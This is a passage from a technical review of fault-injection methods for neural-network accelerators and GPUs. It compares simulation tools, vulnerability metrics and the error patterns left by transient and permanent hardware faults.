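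Grouping flip-flops into a few types can also hide differences between them. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) injected faults into the RTL of a systolic array with 8-bit inputs and weights. In a three-layer digit classifier, up to about 25% of flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed the classification, while flips in the 8-bit registers had little effect. They explain that an accumulator can hold much larger errors and keeps a partial sum for many cycles. A pooling register, which keeps the largest of several outputs, also holds its value for a long time, but its errors stayed small and rarely changed the classification. If a category mixes such registers, each needs its own A(j).

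The assumption of a single flip is sound for independent particle strikes. For an 8×8 array with 4,648 flip-flops in geostationary orbit, Jonckers and colleagues calculated in 2024 a probability of about 1.5 × 10^−16 for one flip in a given clock cycle and about 10^−32 for two. Their calculation does not cover a single particle that flips several neighbouring bits. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors* (2021), Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson expect lower voltages to make such faults more likely. On the grid, such a fault would cover several cells in the same column. Which flip-flops it hit would depend on the chip's physical layout, which the formula leaves out.

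### Accuracy after a fault and the failure rate

RA is the accuracy given that a fault has occurred, so it does not reflect how many faults occur. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues considered hardened flip-flops with a raw rate of 200 FIT per megabyte, compared with 600 for ordinary ones. If designers hardened only the weight flip-flops in the systolic array, total faults would fall by about a fifth, but the share of remaining faults that hit control would rise from 17% to about 21%. RA could then fall even though the chip would be safer.

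By the same formula, hardening every flip-flop equally would not change RA. But in the paper's MobileNet experiment, hardening one type of flip-flop gave an RA between the values for no hardening and full hardening. The experiment's RA values presumably reflect the smaller number of faults in some way that the formula does not show.

Schirmeier and colleagues showed that such conditional figures can mislead. When they protected a program with checksums and duplicate data, the expected number of failures rose almost sixfold, even though the share of harmless faults rose from 87.07% to 98.76%. The protected program ran about 32 times as long and so received many more faults.

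The same problem arises when comparing neural networks of different sizes. In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) removed channels from ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 in ten steps until 20% remained, and retrained the networks after each step. They then injected 102,600 single flips into each version. Flips changed the answer more often in smaller networks. But the smallest versions also needed less than 20% of the original operations, and Vinck and colleagues assumed that the chance of a particle strike during a run falls in proportion to the number of operations. With a fixed number of images per second, ResNet-18's estimated failure rate stayed roughly level as it shrank, and MobileNetV2's fell slightly. Ranking by RA would put the smallest ResNet-18 below the original, even though the two would fail about equally often.

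## Simulating the struck circuit and running the rest in software

FIdelity and *Thales* replace the circuit with rules about which outputs a fault corrupts and how often, whereas cross-layer simulation still simulates the circuit, but as little of it as possible. A transient fault strikes one part of the chip for a moment, and the rest of the run is ordinary arithmetic, which PyTorch does much faster than a hardware simulator. The network therefore runs in software up to the layer under test. The program then passes a small part of that layer's matrix multiplication to an RTL simulator, which injects the fault, and puts the wrong result back into the layer's output. The remaining layers run in software.

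Simulating everything at RTL soon becomes impractical, even for a small design. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger for Belle II* (2026) tests a network that selects data in a particle physics experiment. Injecting one fault per run, until each of the network's 211,245 signals had been covered, would have taken about 488 days even with parallel simulations. The researchers instead injected several faults per run, at a rate far above the real one, and could only compare the reliability of the design's parts with one another.

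### ENFOR-SA step by step

ENFOR-SA, the tool that Tonetto and colleagues published in February 2026, works with the Gemmini systolic array. It starts from the RTL of a complete chip, with a processor core, caches, on-chip memory and the array. ENFOR-SA extracts the array and adds small adapters that take over the functions of the surrounding circuits, such as feeding in each row of data at the right time. Verilator, an open-source simulator, then translates the array into a C++ program that matches its behavior cycle by cycle. Engineers do this preparation once for each hardware configuration and can then test any number of networks.

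A single injection has five steps:

1. PyTorch runs the network up to the chosen layer, where a hook takes over.
2. If the layer is convolutional, the hook rewrites it as a matrix multiplication by copying the patch of the image under each filter position into a matrix. Vision transformers need no such step, because the tool targets matrix multiplications in their attention blocks and final layer.
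3. The hook passes one tile of activations and one tile of weights to the simulated array.
4. The array loads its starting sums and multiplies the tiles, while the tool flips a bit in one processing element.
5. The tool writes the resulting tile into the layer's output. PyTorch computes the remaining layers, and the tool compares the top label with that of the fault-free run.

ENFOR-SA's bit flip relies on the order in which Verilator's C++ program updates registers. If data move from register A to register B in every clock cycle, the program first copies A into B and then gives A its new value. ENFOR-SA flips a bit in A just before the copy, so B receives the wrong value and A immediately gets correct data. The result is the same as if a particle had struck B. Neighbouring elements in a systolic array pass on weights, activations and control signals this way, so the method needs no changes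 to the hardware description.

HDFIT, an older toolkit from Intel, adds fault-injection code to every assignment in the design. An 8×8 array has 632 assignments, and the simulator processes the extra code for all of them in every cycle, although only one contains a fault. Across five array sizes, ENFOR-SA simulated a layer 2.03 times as fast as HDFIT on average. Tonetto and colleagues gave both tools the same random matrices, fault locations and cycles, and the output matrices were identical. This is good evidence that the shortcut injects the intended fault, but both tools simulated the same array, so the comparison does not test the array against a complete chip.

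For the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50, simulating the array alone was 569 times faster on average than simulating the full chip. The speedup ranged from 1,156 times for a 4×4 array to 199 times for a 64×64 array, which makes up more of the chip. These timings are for simulating the whole layer, but a fault injection simulates only one tile, so the saving there should be larger.

Over a campaign of nearly 42 million fault injections, ENFOR-SA was on average 6% slower than flipping bits in software. The slowdown ranged from 1.3% for InceptionV3 to 14.7% for MobileNetV2. Across all ten networks, the RTL injections took about 99 hours and the software injections about 96.

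### Vulnerability in software and in the array

The average PVF of 2.98% and AVF of 0.55% from this campaign conceal large differences between the networks.

| Network (int8) | Critical faults, software injection (PVF) | Critical faults, RTL injection in the array (AVF) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
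| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

The two vision transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S, account for much of the gap between the means. Without them, the means for the eight convolutional networks are 1.36% and 0.47%, a ratio of 2.9. Tonetto and colleagues do not explain why the transformers differ so much from the convolutional networks.

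They attribute the general gap to masking in the hardware, which software injection bypasses. For example, zero activations mask wrong weights, most often in the last columns. If each activation independently had a 50% chance of being zero, an 8×8 array would mask half of the weight flips in the last column but only 0.4% (0.5^8) of those in the first.

Rounding masks other errors after the multiplication. The accelerator that Jonckers and colleagues (2025) simulated adds up products in 32 bits, then shifts the sum to the right, rounds it and limits it to the 8-bit range. With a shift of eight places, one step of the 8-bit result equals 256 in the 32-bit sum. A flip in bit 3 changes the sum by 8, so rounding usually removes it. The upper limit hides some errors in large sums, and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, hides others. A tool that flips a bit in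 the finished 8-bit activation leaves out all this masking.

Masking is probably only part of the explanation. When a tool edits a layer's input, the wrong value reaches every output that depends on it, but a flip in a data register of an 8×8 array reaches at most eight outputs.

Faults in control signals produce errors that a bit flip in a tensor does not reproduce. A flip in Gemmini's *propagate* signal, which makes an element take the partial sum from the element above, can corrupt the outputs of the struck element and all those below it in the column. In an 8×8 array, this averages 4.5 outputs if all rows are equally likely to be hit. With ResNet-50, control faults in the upper rows changed the label most often. An engineer who can protect only some of the elements would need to know which rows are most vulnerable, and software injection cannot provide this information.

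The AVFs cover only faults that strike while the array is multiplying. They leave out the time the array spends waiting for data, when a flip may do no harm. Tonetto and colleagues also injected 500 faults per input into every layer, however long the layer takes to run. *Thales* would give more weight to slow layers, because a particle is more likely to strike during them. The figures fairly compare two ways of injecting faults, but a failure rate for a real device would need to account for both waiting time and layer run time.

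### Other ways to divide the work

*SiFI-AI* (Hoefer, Kempf and colleagues, 2023) had already combined PyTorch with RTL simulation of single Gemmini tiles. According to a review on the semiconductor industry site SemiWiki, the team injected 1.5 million faults into a 16×16 array running ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet. The tool was seven times as fast as an earlier method for GPUs, and faults in a control signal did much more harm than faults in data registers. Tonetto and colleagues object that SiFI-AI requires engineers to annotate the hardware description for each fault target, which also slows the simulation.

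SiFI-AI's failure rates are not comparable with ENFOR-SA's. In SiFI-AI, faults in the first ten layers changed the label in 2% to 8% of cases, whereas Tonetto and colleagues measured AVFs of about 0.6% for the same two networks. SiFI-AI's figures are higher partly because it uses conditions to avoid injecting faults that the hardware would mask, and because the early layers were the most sensitive. The percentages do not reflect how often faults occur, so they do not support one SemiWiki reviewer's view that 2% to 8% is far too high for a self-driving car.

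Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues (2023) simulate a whole output channel instead of a tile in *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators*. They wrote their own array in RTL, with sides of 7 to 28 elements, and used it to compute one channel of the first layer of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. During this computation, they fixed one bit of an element's input at 0 or 1. Faults in the weight inputs did more harm near the top of the array, because weights moved downwards. Testing 15,000 faults on 100 images would have taken about 35 days at two seconds per simulation, but the framework took about three days, partly because it ran simulations in parallel.

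A stuck input that affects only one layer is an unusual fault. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest that it could represent a disturbance that lasts while the first layer runs, or a permanent defect in an array that the chip uses only for that layer. Unlike ENFOR-SA, which simulates a single tile, their framework can follow a fault through a whole channel, but it simulates more hardware for each fault.

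Intel's researchers put the faults into the software library that multiplies matrices, so that any program using the library can run with them. In *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022), the library first computes the correct product at full speed. If a fault in a buffer changes a block of numbers from B to B′, the affected block of the output becomes

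C′ = C − A × B + A × B′

where C is the correct block and A is the block that the hardware multiplies by B. A large matrix multiplication consists of thousands of such block operations, so two more make little difference. The researchers ran 24,800 images through ResNet-50 for each of several simulated accelerators. Accuracy fell less when the hardware worked on smaller blocks, because a wrong buffer value then reached fewer outputs. The formula is only approximate for floating-point numbers, whose sum depends on the order of addition. For faults inside the arithmetic units, the method has to recompute the running sum and simulate the faulty operation.

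Intel Labs' *The Hardware Design Fault Injection Toolkit (HDFIT)* describes a tool from the same group that converts an array's RTL into a gate-level description and adds a fault-injection signal to every gate. A modified library then sends selected tiles to the simulated array. In *HPC Hardware Design Reliability Benchmarking With HDFIT*, Omland, Netti and colleagues (2023) applied HDFIT to scientific programs, whose users can often tolerate small numerical errors.

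HDFIT can reproduce masking between gates, which an RTL simulation of register faults leaves out. However, it is slower and has no ready-made connection to PyTorch. Tonetto and colleagues ran it at RTL for their comparison, so their results do not show how much gate-level detail would change the AVF. Intel stopped maintaining the toolkit in 2023. *Fault-Injection with Verilator* (Schröter, 2026) describes an extension that would build fault injection into Verilator, which could make separate toolkits less necessary.

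SAFFIRA replaces the hardware description with equations. Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues (2024), in *SAFFIRA*, describe the multiplication of two matrices on a systolic array by three equations. The first adds one product to a running sum:

S(i, j, k) = S(i, j, k − 1) + x × y

Here S(i, j, k) is the sum for the output in row i and column j after k products, x is the value the element receives from its left neighbour, and y is the value from the element above. The other two equations pass x along the row and y down the column unchanged. In the tested version, element (i, j) carries out operation (i, j, k) in cycle i + j + k. To simulate a fault, the tool changes S, x or y at one point, and the equations carry the error onwards. For example, if element (2, 3) passes on a wrong x for the fifth product, the error enters the fifth product of every output in row 2 from column 4 onwards.

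SAFFIRA completed 16.3 simulations per second, compared with 5.8 for the channel-level framework and 0.007 for RTL simulation. The paper also reports that 500 inferences took about ten minutes, or less than one per second, so the 16.3 figure may include parallel runs on the server's 40 processor cores.

The equations keep the timing and direction of the data but contain no control signals, so they cannot reproduce the column of errors that Gemmini's *propagate* signal causes. Taheri and colleagues say the method is as accurate as RTL simulation. A longer account, *SAFFIRA A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Systolic-Array DNN Accelerators* (Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025), makes the same claim. But both papers compare the method with RTL only on speed, not on whether the two produce the same wrong outputs. The equations may well be exact for faults in the data registers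 of a matching array, since they follow the same schedule as the array.

In December 2025, Jonckers and colleagues instead simulated the accelerator's whole data pipeline at RTL, including rounding, activation functions and pooling. Their simulation shows what happens to an error after it leaves the array, but they could run it only on very small networks, and the results may not hold for larger ones. When LeNet classified handwritten digits, at most about 2.5% of flips in any group of registers changed the classification. When it classified the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, 30% of flips in the accumulator did. They attribute the increase to the network's lower fault-free accuracy, 70.8% against 98.6%, which left smaller margins between the right label and the next one. ENFOR-SA omits the later stages of the hardware pipeline but can test networks with tens of millions of parameters.

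### Emulation on reconfigurable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can configure. An accelerator design loaded onto one runs as real hardware, so engineers can study faults without a slow simulator. In *Late Breaking Result*, Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025) put a version of the NVDLA accelerator with 64 multipliers on an FPGA and added circuits that replace any chosen multiplier's output with a constant. These circuits increased the logic by less than 1% and did not slow the accelerator down.

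The emulator ran ResNet-18 with faults at 217 images per second, compared with about 176 without faults on a desktop processor using four threads. Masar and colleagues contrast their speed with 5.8 simulations per second for SAFFIRA, but Taheri and colleagues give that figure for the channel-level framework. The emulator was still more than ten times as fast as SAFFIRA, which computed only two layers. The emulator runs the complete accelerator with its real schedule, but it can inject only constant values at the multipliers' outputs. Injecting bit flips into registers or control signals would require further changes to the design.

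AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a commercial accelerator for FPGAs, does not allow such changes because AMD keeps the design secret. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) instead flipped bits in the FPGA's configuration memory, which determines what its circuits do. They injected 5,000 faults for each of 14 image classifiers and tested every fault on 500 images. Each injection took about 10.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent reconfiguring the chip. They also injected faults into the weights and activations of the same networks in software.

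| Effect on the 500 images | Faults in the DPU | Faults in weights | Faults in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Different confidence, same labels | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of labels changed | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of labels changed | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults. This is true among faults that had any effect, where about 98% of those in the DPU changed a label or stopped the device, compared with 50% for weights and 25% for activations. Among all injected faults, however, the shares were 14% for the DPU, 50% for weights and 19% for activations. The DPU's share of harmless faults is high partly because many configuration bits in an FPGA do not control any active logic.

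The software and hardware tests also differed in number format and in the kind of fault. The software networks used FP32, in which a flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous value, while the DPU used 8-bit integers. A flip in configuration memory alters the circuit itself until someone reloads the configuration, so it resembles a permanent defect more than a brief upset in a register. The experiment provides useful evidence about this FPGA accelerator, but it cannot settle how well a software flip represents a transient fault in a chip with fixed circuitry.

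### Circuits outside the simulation

ENFOR-SA's adapters always deliver the right data at the right time, but on a real chip, faults can also strike the circuits that deliver the data. The simulation omits Gemmini's on-chip memory, data-transfer engine, activation unit and main control logic. On NVDLA, He and colleagues found that global control contributed most to the failure rate. The Belle II study looked specifically for deadlocks, time-outs and damaged data packets, and simulating an isolated array would miss most such failures. The mean AVF of 0.55% therefore does not estimate how often a fault anywhere in the chip would change the answer.

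Simulating a single tile also assumes that the fault is gone before the next tile arrives. But a wrong weight in the on-chip memory can affect many tiles, and a permanent defect affects every tile that the faulty element computes. Many accelerators contain several arrays, so the experimenter needs to know which array receives which tile. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation* gives the example of ten matrix multiplications that each use four of a chip's 16 arrays, which allows about 10^46 possible assignments. Until a model of the scheduler is available, the paper suggests calculating only a best and a worst case.

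Nearly all this work uses open designs rather than commercial ones. Studying an open array can reveal how a type of circuit fails, but the numbers may not apply to a product with different protection or data flow. For example, in the array that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, the weights stay in place and the partial sums move, so a flip in a weight cannot spread along a row as it does in the Gemmini configuration that Tonetto and colleagues tested.

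RTL is a simplified description of a chip. ENFOR-SA flips one bit in one register, so it does not model voltage pulses in the gates between registers, signals that arrive late, or a particle that upsets several neighbouring cells. HDFIT adds the gates, but an ordinary gate-level simulation still does not model the charge that a particle leaves in a transistor. Jonckers and colleagues acknowledge that beam tests represent real conditions more accurately. The check of ENFOR-SA compared it with HDFIT, another simulation, and not with a physical Gemmini chip.

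## Permanent faults and the error patterns they leave

ENFOR-SA simulates a single tile, but a manufacturing defect or a worn-out wire persists across tiles, layers and images. To predict its effects, a fault model has to account for how the same faulty circuit affects all the different values that pass through it.

### Many weights pass through one faulty unit

An experimenter can imitate a permanent fault by fixing one bit of a stored weight at 0 or 1 for a whole test. This represents a defect in a memory cell that is always used for the same weight, but not a defective wire in a multiplier, because the multiplier handles many weights in turn.

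Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, describe which unit handles which weight in an array modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Each unit keeps one weight while the inputs stream past it, and the partial sums move down the columns. In an array of N × N units, the weight that connects input j to output i of a fully connected layer goes to

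row j mod N, column i mod N

where mod gives the remainder after division. Their speech recogniser has layers with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, and their array has 256 × 256 units. Each unit therefore handles between 49 and 64 weights of such a layer, as well as weights from other layers.

The hardware fault closest to the stuck-weight model is a stuck bit in the register that holds the weight. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for locating faulty units, describes how this fault corrupts every multiplication with the loaded weight, unless that bit of the weight already matches the stuck value. When the array loads the next tile, the register holds a different weight, so the error may disappear or change sign.

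Zhang and colleagues note that loading a weight of zero doesn't disable a faulty unit, since a defect in the multiplier or adder can still change the sum that passes through. They therefore added a bypass around each unit, which increased the area by about 9%.

A stuck control wire can produce two different answers to the same calculation, so this permanent fault would look transient to software. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) simulated an open-source processor in which the wire that marks an operand as ready was stuck at 1, then ran the same multiplication twice in a row. The first multiplication started before its operand had arrived from memory and used a zero instead. The operand had arrived by the time the second one started, so the product was correct.

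### A worked example with one stuck accumulator bit

One example is a column of a 4×4 TPU-type array, where each unit adds its product to the sum from the unit above. In the second unit from the top, the accumulator bit worth 8 is stuck.

| Weights, top to bottom | Inputs | Correct sum in the second unit | Correct output | Output if the bit is stuck at 1 | Output if the bit is stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
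| 3, 5, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 21 | 31 | 39 | 31 |
| 3, 5, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| 3, 5, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 6, 3 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

When the sum is 8, a bit stuck at 1 does no harm because that bit should be 1 anyway. When the sum is 21 or 0, the bit should be 0, and the fault adds 8. The inputs 2, 3, 1, 2 appear twice in the table, and whether the defect causes an error depends on the weights loaded in the array.

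No single wrong weight would produce the same outputs, because a wrong weight changes the result in proportion to its input, whereas this defect adds either 8 or nothing. One stuck bit can also change several bits of the output, because later additions carry the error into higher bits. For example, the change from 31 to 39 is 011111 to 100111 in binary, which differs in three places.

Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues (2020), in *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, derived equations for faults in an array of this size. A stuck bit worth M in a weight register changes the column's output by M times the input, in one direction or the other, or has no effect. A bit stuck at 1 in an accumulator can do more harm, because in their design the units produce an output in every clock cycle, even when they have no work. The faulty unit then sends M down the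 column again and again, and the accumulator at the bottom adds it all up. For a layer of N neurons, with the faulty unit in row d counted from the bottom, the error is

(2N − d + 1) × M if the bit should be 0, and (2N − d) × M if it should be 1

In the example, this would add 48 or 40 to the output instead of 8 or 0. An array that discards the outputs of idle units would not have this problem. The error from a fault in a high bit can also overflow the accumulator. With M = 256 and the fault in the top row, the formula can give an error of 1,024, which a 10-bit accumulator stores as 0, so the fault has no effect on the output.

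Kundu and colleagues checked some of their conclusions with a digit classifier in Keras. Holding the highest bit of the weights at a constant value lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.72% to about 10% or 11%. They could not check the effect of the faulty unit's position, because Keras gives no access to the sums inside the array.

### Stuck-at faults in larger arrays

The harm a stuck bit does depends strongly on its position in the unit. In *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators*, Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues simulated a 128×128 array running a version of LeNet on 100 images of handwritten digits. They held one bit at a time at a constant value on the connections of 185 units. They counted a fault as critical if it pushed accuracy below 95% in the 32-bit version or 90% in the 16-bit version.

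| Location of the stuck bit | 32-bit, stuck at 0 | 32-bit, stuck at 1 | 16-bit, stuck at 0 | 16-bit, stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier input A | 0% | 0.07% | 0% | 2.18% |
| Multiplier input B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Incoming partial sum | 11.06% | 24.37% | 2% | 15.38% |
| Multiplier output | 2.05% | 15.10% | 1.93% | 9.38% |

Bits stuck at 1 were worse than bits stuck at 0 because of the range of the data. In one unit, the partial sums never exceeded 80. FP32 numbers between 2 and 80 have zeros in the second to fifth exponent bits, so a bit stuck at 0 there changes nothing, while a bit stuck at 1 multiplies the number by at least 256.

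Faults in the multiplier inputs, which carry the weights and activations that application-level tools change, were almost always harmless. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute this to the weights being small. That does not account for the highest exponent bit, which makes even a small weight enormous if it is stuck at 1. The faults may be harmless because a network as small as LeNet leaves many units with zeros on both inputs, so any error on one input is multiplied by zero. The results probably reflect how LeNet fits on the array as much as how multipliers behave in general.

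Zhang and colleagues found much greater damage. They synthesised their array down to gates and held random wires inside its arithmetic circuits at constant values. With only four of about 65,000 units faulty, the accuracy of the speech recogniser fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that at most roughly 7% of faults are critical. At that rate, four random faults would include a critical one only about a quarter of the time, so the number of faults can't explain the difference. The speech recogniser has 183 possible outputs and much wider layers than LeNet, which probably makes it more sensitive.

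The faulty units often corrupted high bits of the sums, and the wrong outputs were far larger than the correct ones. With the bypass switched on, the same network lost almost no accuracy even when a quarter of the units were faulty, so most of the damage came from large wrong values rather than missing weights. A simulation that represents a dead unit by zero weights would miss nearly all of that damage. Zhang and colleagues left out control logic because it takes up very little of their design. This omission may still understate the damage, given how much control faults contributed on NVDLA.

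The direction in which data move determines the error pattern. In a TPU-type array, a stuck accumulator bit can affect every output of its column. If each unit instead keeps the sum for one output, as in the array that Ahmadilivani and colleagues studied, the same defect affects one output per tile, always in the same position. Agarwal, Chan and colleagues (2023) injected stuck-at faults into the RTL of systolic arrays and found that the error patterns fall into a few well-defined spatial classes. They compared both arrangements, and convolutions and matrix multiplications of different sizes.

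### Stuck registers and arithmetic units in a GPU

GPUs assign work to their circuits as a program runs, so a defect is less directly linked to the numbers it corrupts. In *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022) extended the instruction-level tool NVBitFI to imitate permanent faults.

To imitate a defective register, the user chooses a multiprocessor, a thread, a register and a bit. The tool then forces that bit to 0 or 1 each time the thread writes to the register. When LeNet ran on a small GPU with one multiprocessor, 74.76% of these faults caused a crash or hang, and 2.73% changed the classification. On a GPU with 38 multiprocessors, the figures were 64.07% and 0.51%. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of multiprocessors, since a defect in one of 38 affects a smaller part of the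 work.

These figures are probably high for an average register, because the experiment covered only the first ten registers, which the researchers chose after measuring how often the programs used each one.

Faults in the arithmetic units were milder. About 92% of faults in the floating-point units had no effect on LeNet, and 0.56% changed the classification. In the integer units, 24.82% caused a crash or hang. Faults in the special function units, which compute functions such as exponentials, were the most dangerous for accuracy, with 10.37% changing the classification. The tool modeled all these defects as single-bit flips, and the researchers call the results optimistic. A description of a defective arithmetic unit's gates is needed to study what it really produces.

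### Three million hours of gate-level simulation

NVIDIA has such descriptions. In May 2026, Tung and colleagues at the company published a study of a simulated data-centre GPU, reduced to two multiprocessors. It had arithmetic units, tensor cores, schedulers and caches, and error correction protected its memories.

Each of the 63 micro-benchmarks was a short test program that repeated one operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, in one number format. The inputs were random numbers or standard test patterns. In each simulation, one wire in the multiprocessors was stuck at 0 or 1 throughout. To save time, the researchers first discarded wires that a program's inputs could not test, which in one case cut 6,925 candidates to 1,507. They then compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run.

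More than three million simulator hours produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 crashes, hangs or flagged errors. These counts do not give a vulnerability factor, because the researchers had already removed many harmless faults. The silent cases contained about 600 million corrupted values:

| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Ordinary number with flipped bits | 48.31% |
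| Positive infinity | 0.49% |
| NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result) | 0.39% |
| Negative infinity | 0.13% |

The percentages count corrupted values rather than faults, so a small number of very destructive faults may dominate the table. Program outputs ranged from 1.8 kilobytes to 64 megabytes. A fault that corrupts a quarter of a 64-megabyte output of 32-bit numbers adds about four million values to the total, as many as 4,000 faults that corrupt a thousand values each.

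Training software often checks for NaN and infinity, and Tung and colleagues infer from the pooled total of 1.01% that such checks may catch only a small part of silent corruptions. But a single NaN is enough to trigger a check. If a fault corrupted 500 values and each independently had a 1% chance of becoming NaN or infinite, the check would catch it more than 99% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and these special values may come from relatively few faults, so the share of faults caught could be much lower, and it can't be determined from the pooled total.

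### Control, buffer and compute faults

The researchers also separated the results by the circuit that contained the fault.

| Faulty circuit | Extent of the corruption | Typical wrong values | Spacing of the corrupted addresses, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control logic | often 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output | mostly zeros | 2 (floating point) |
| Data buffers: first-level cache and core input/output | large | mostly ordinary bit flips | 8 or 16 (cache-miss circuits) |
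| Compute: arithmetic units and tensor cores | smaller for each fault | mostly ordinary bit flips | 4 (arithmetic units, FP32), 16 (tensor cores, floating point) |

Control logic distributes tasks, so one fault in it can cancel or misdirect many calculations. FIdelity counts faults in global control as failures, whereas this study records the values they produce. Faults in data buffers spread because many numbers pass through the same circuit. A compute fault usually affects only one of several parallel paths, but compute units take up most of the area, so they contain most of the possible defects. Tensor cores were also the most likely source of NaN and infinity.

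Tung and colleagues found the spacing by dividing each corrupted address by 32, the number of threads in a warp, and counting how often each remainder occurred. A spacing of 8 means, for example, that positions 3, 11, 19 and 27 in each group of 32 have similar error rates. Threads at these positions probably share a circuit. A tool that corrupts randomly chosen elements of a tensor would not reproduce this pattern.

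The published error rates are averages over all the faults in a unit and all the programs with the same number format. They show that some positions fail equally often, but not whether those positions fail together, because two separate faults that each corrupt one position would give the same average as one fault that corrupts both.

### Multi-bit errors

For every unit and format, at most 40% of ordinary corrupted values had exactly one flipped bit, compared with the 72% to 98% that the paper cites for CPUs. Many of the others had an intermediate number of flipped bits. The carries in the worked example show one way a single stuck wire can flip multiple bits, though the study does not trace the cause of each pattern.

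Low bits flipped more often than high ones, and the exponent of a floating-point number changed least. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the simpler logic that handles exponents. A tool that flips one random bit of an FP32 number hits the exponent a quarter of the time, which is probably too often for these faults. It also flips too few bits, and a value with ten flipped bits is more likely to include a harmful flip. These two errors may partly cancel, so it isn't clear whether random single flips overstate or understate the harm from stuck-at faults.

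### Sampling errors from the measured distributions

Tung and colleagues propose a template for software injection that uses these statistics:

1. Write the output tensor as one long list and divide it into chunks that match the spacing of the warps.
2. Choose an error profile for the operation, the number format and the location of the fault. The profile can describe one simulated fault or a whole hardware unit.
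3. Within each chunk, draw the outcome for the corrupted values from the measured shares of zeros, NaN, infinities and ordinary bit flips.
4. For ordinary bit flips, draw the number and positions of the flipped bits from the measured distributions.

This takes far less computation than gate-level simulation, and it can produce blocks of zeros and multi-bit errors that ordinary tools leave out. A profile for a single fault should also preserve more of the link between errors than an average over a whole unit would. The paper proposes the template but does not test it on a neural network.

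*LLM-PRISM*, by a team with several of the same members, applies a similar idea to training. It replays more than 6,000 error patterns from stuck-at faults in the H100's RTL. The team excluded faults that the GPU masked, corrected or reported. In one example, a fault in a tensor core corrupted the same bit position in 3 × 3 patches of values. In another, a fault in the first-level cache corrupted a whole row of a matrix.

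Within each training run, the tool keeps the faulty GPU, the starting time and the error rate fixed, as a physical defect would. It draws the layer, the part of the calculation, the tile and the bit pattern again for each error, because different work reaches the faulty circuit each time. The error rate is the probability that the defect causes a visible error in a given training step. A rate of 1 represents a defect that causes one in every step, and a low rate represents a defect that causes one only with certain data, voltages or temperatures.

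The team trained two small language models 7,664 times with these faults. Depending on the number format and model, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the fault-free perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Fault rates up to 0.01 had no measurable effect, and the damage began at 0.05. The share of harmless runs therefore depends heavily on the rates the team chose to test. The team based these rates on earlier reliability reports, not on the RTL simulations. *LLM-PRISM* acknowledges that its conclusions hold only if both the error patterns and the rates match real defects.

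*LLM-PRISM* also gives single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, although single-bit flips were a minority in the gate-level results. The inclusion of stuck bits in caches and register files, where one defective cell corrupts one bit, may partly explain the difference.

An error that starts as a finite number can become NaN, because a large wrong number can overflow in a later layer of the network. In FP16 training of the smaller model, the loss became NaN or infinite in 14.6% of runs. Such overflows could not appear in the gate-level study because its test programs stop after one kind of operation.

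### Zeros, test inputs and two multiprocessors

The large share of zeros depends partly on how Tung and colleagues prepared the output memory, which they filled with zeros before each run. If a control fault cancelled a calculation or sent its result to the wrong address, the zero stayed there and counted as a corrupted value. They offer this as an explanation for the zeros, but they do not separate untouched memory from zeros that the faulty circuit wrote.

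Deep learning software often reuses memory without clearing it, so a cancelled calculation would leave an old value behind, perhaps an activation from another layer. That value could do more harm than a zero, because many correct activations are zero anyway and a network may tolerate extra zeros fairly well. A simulation of such software that uses the 50.68% figure would probably underestimate the damage.

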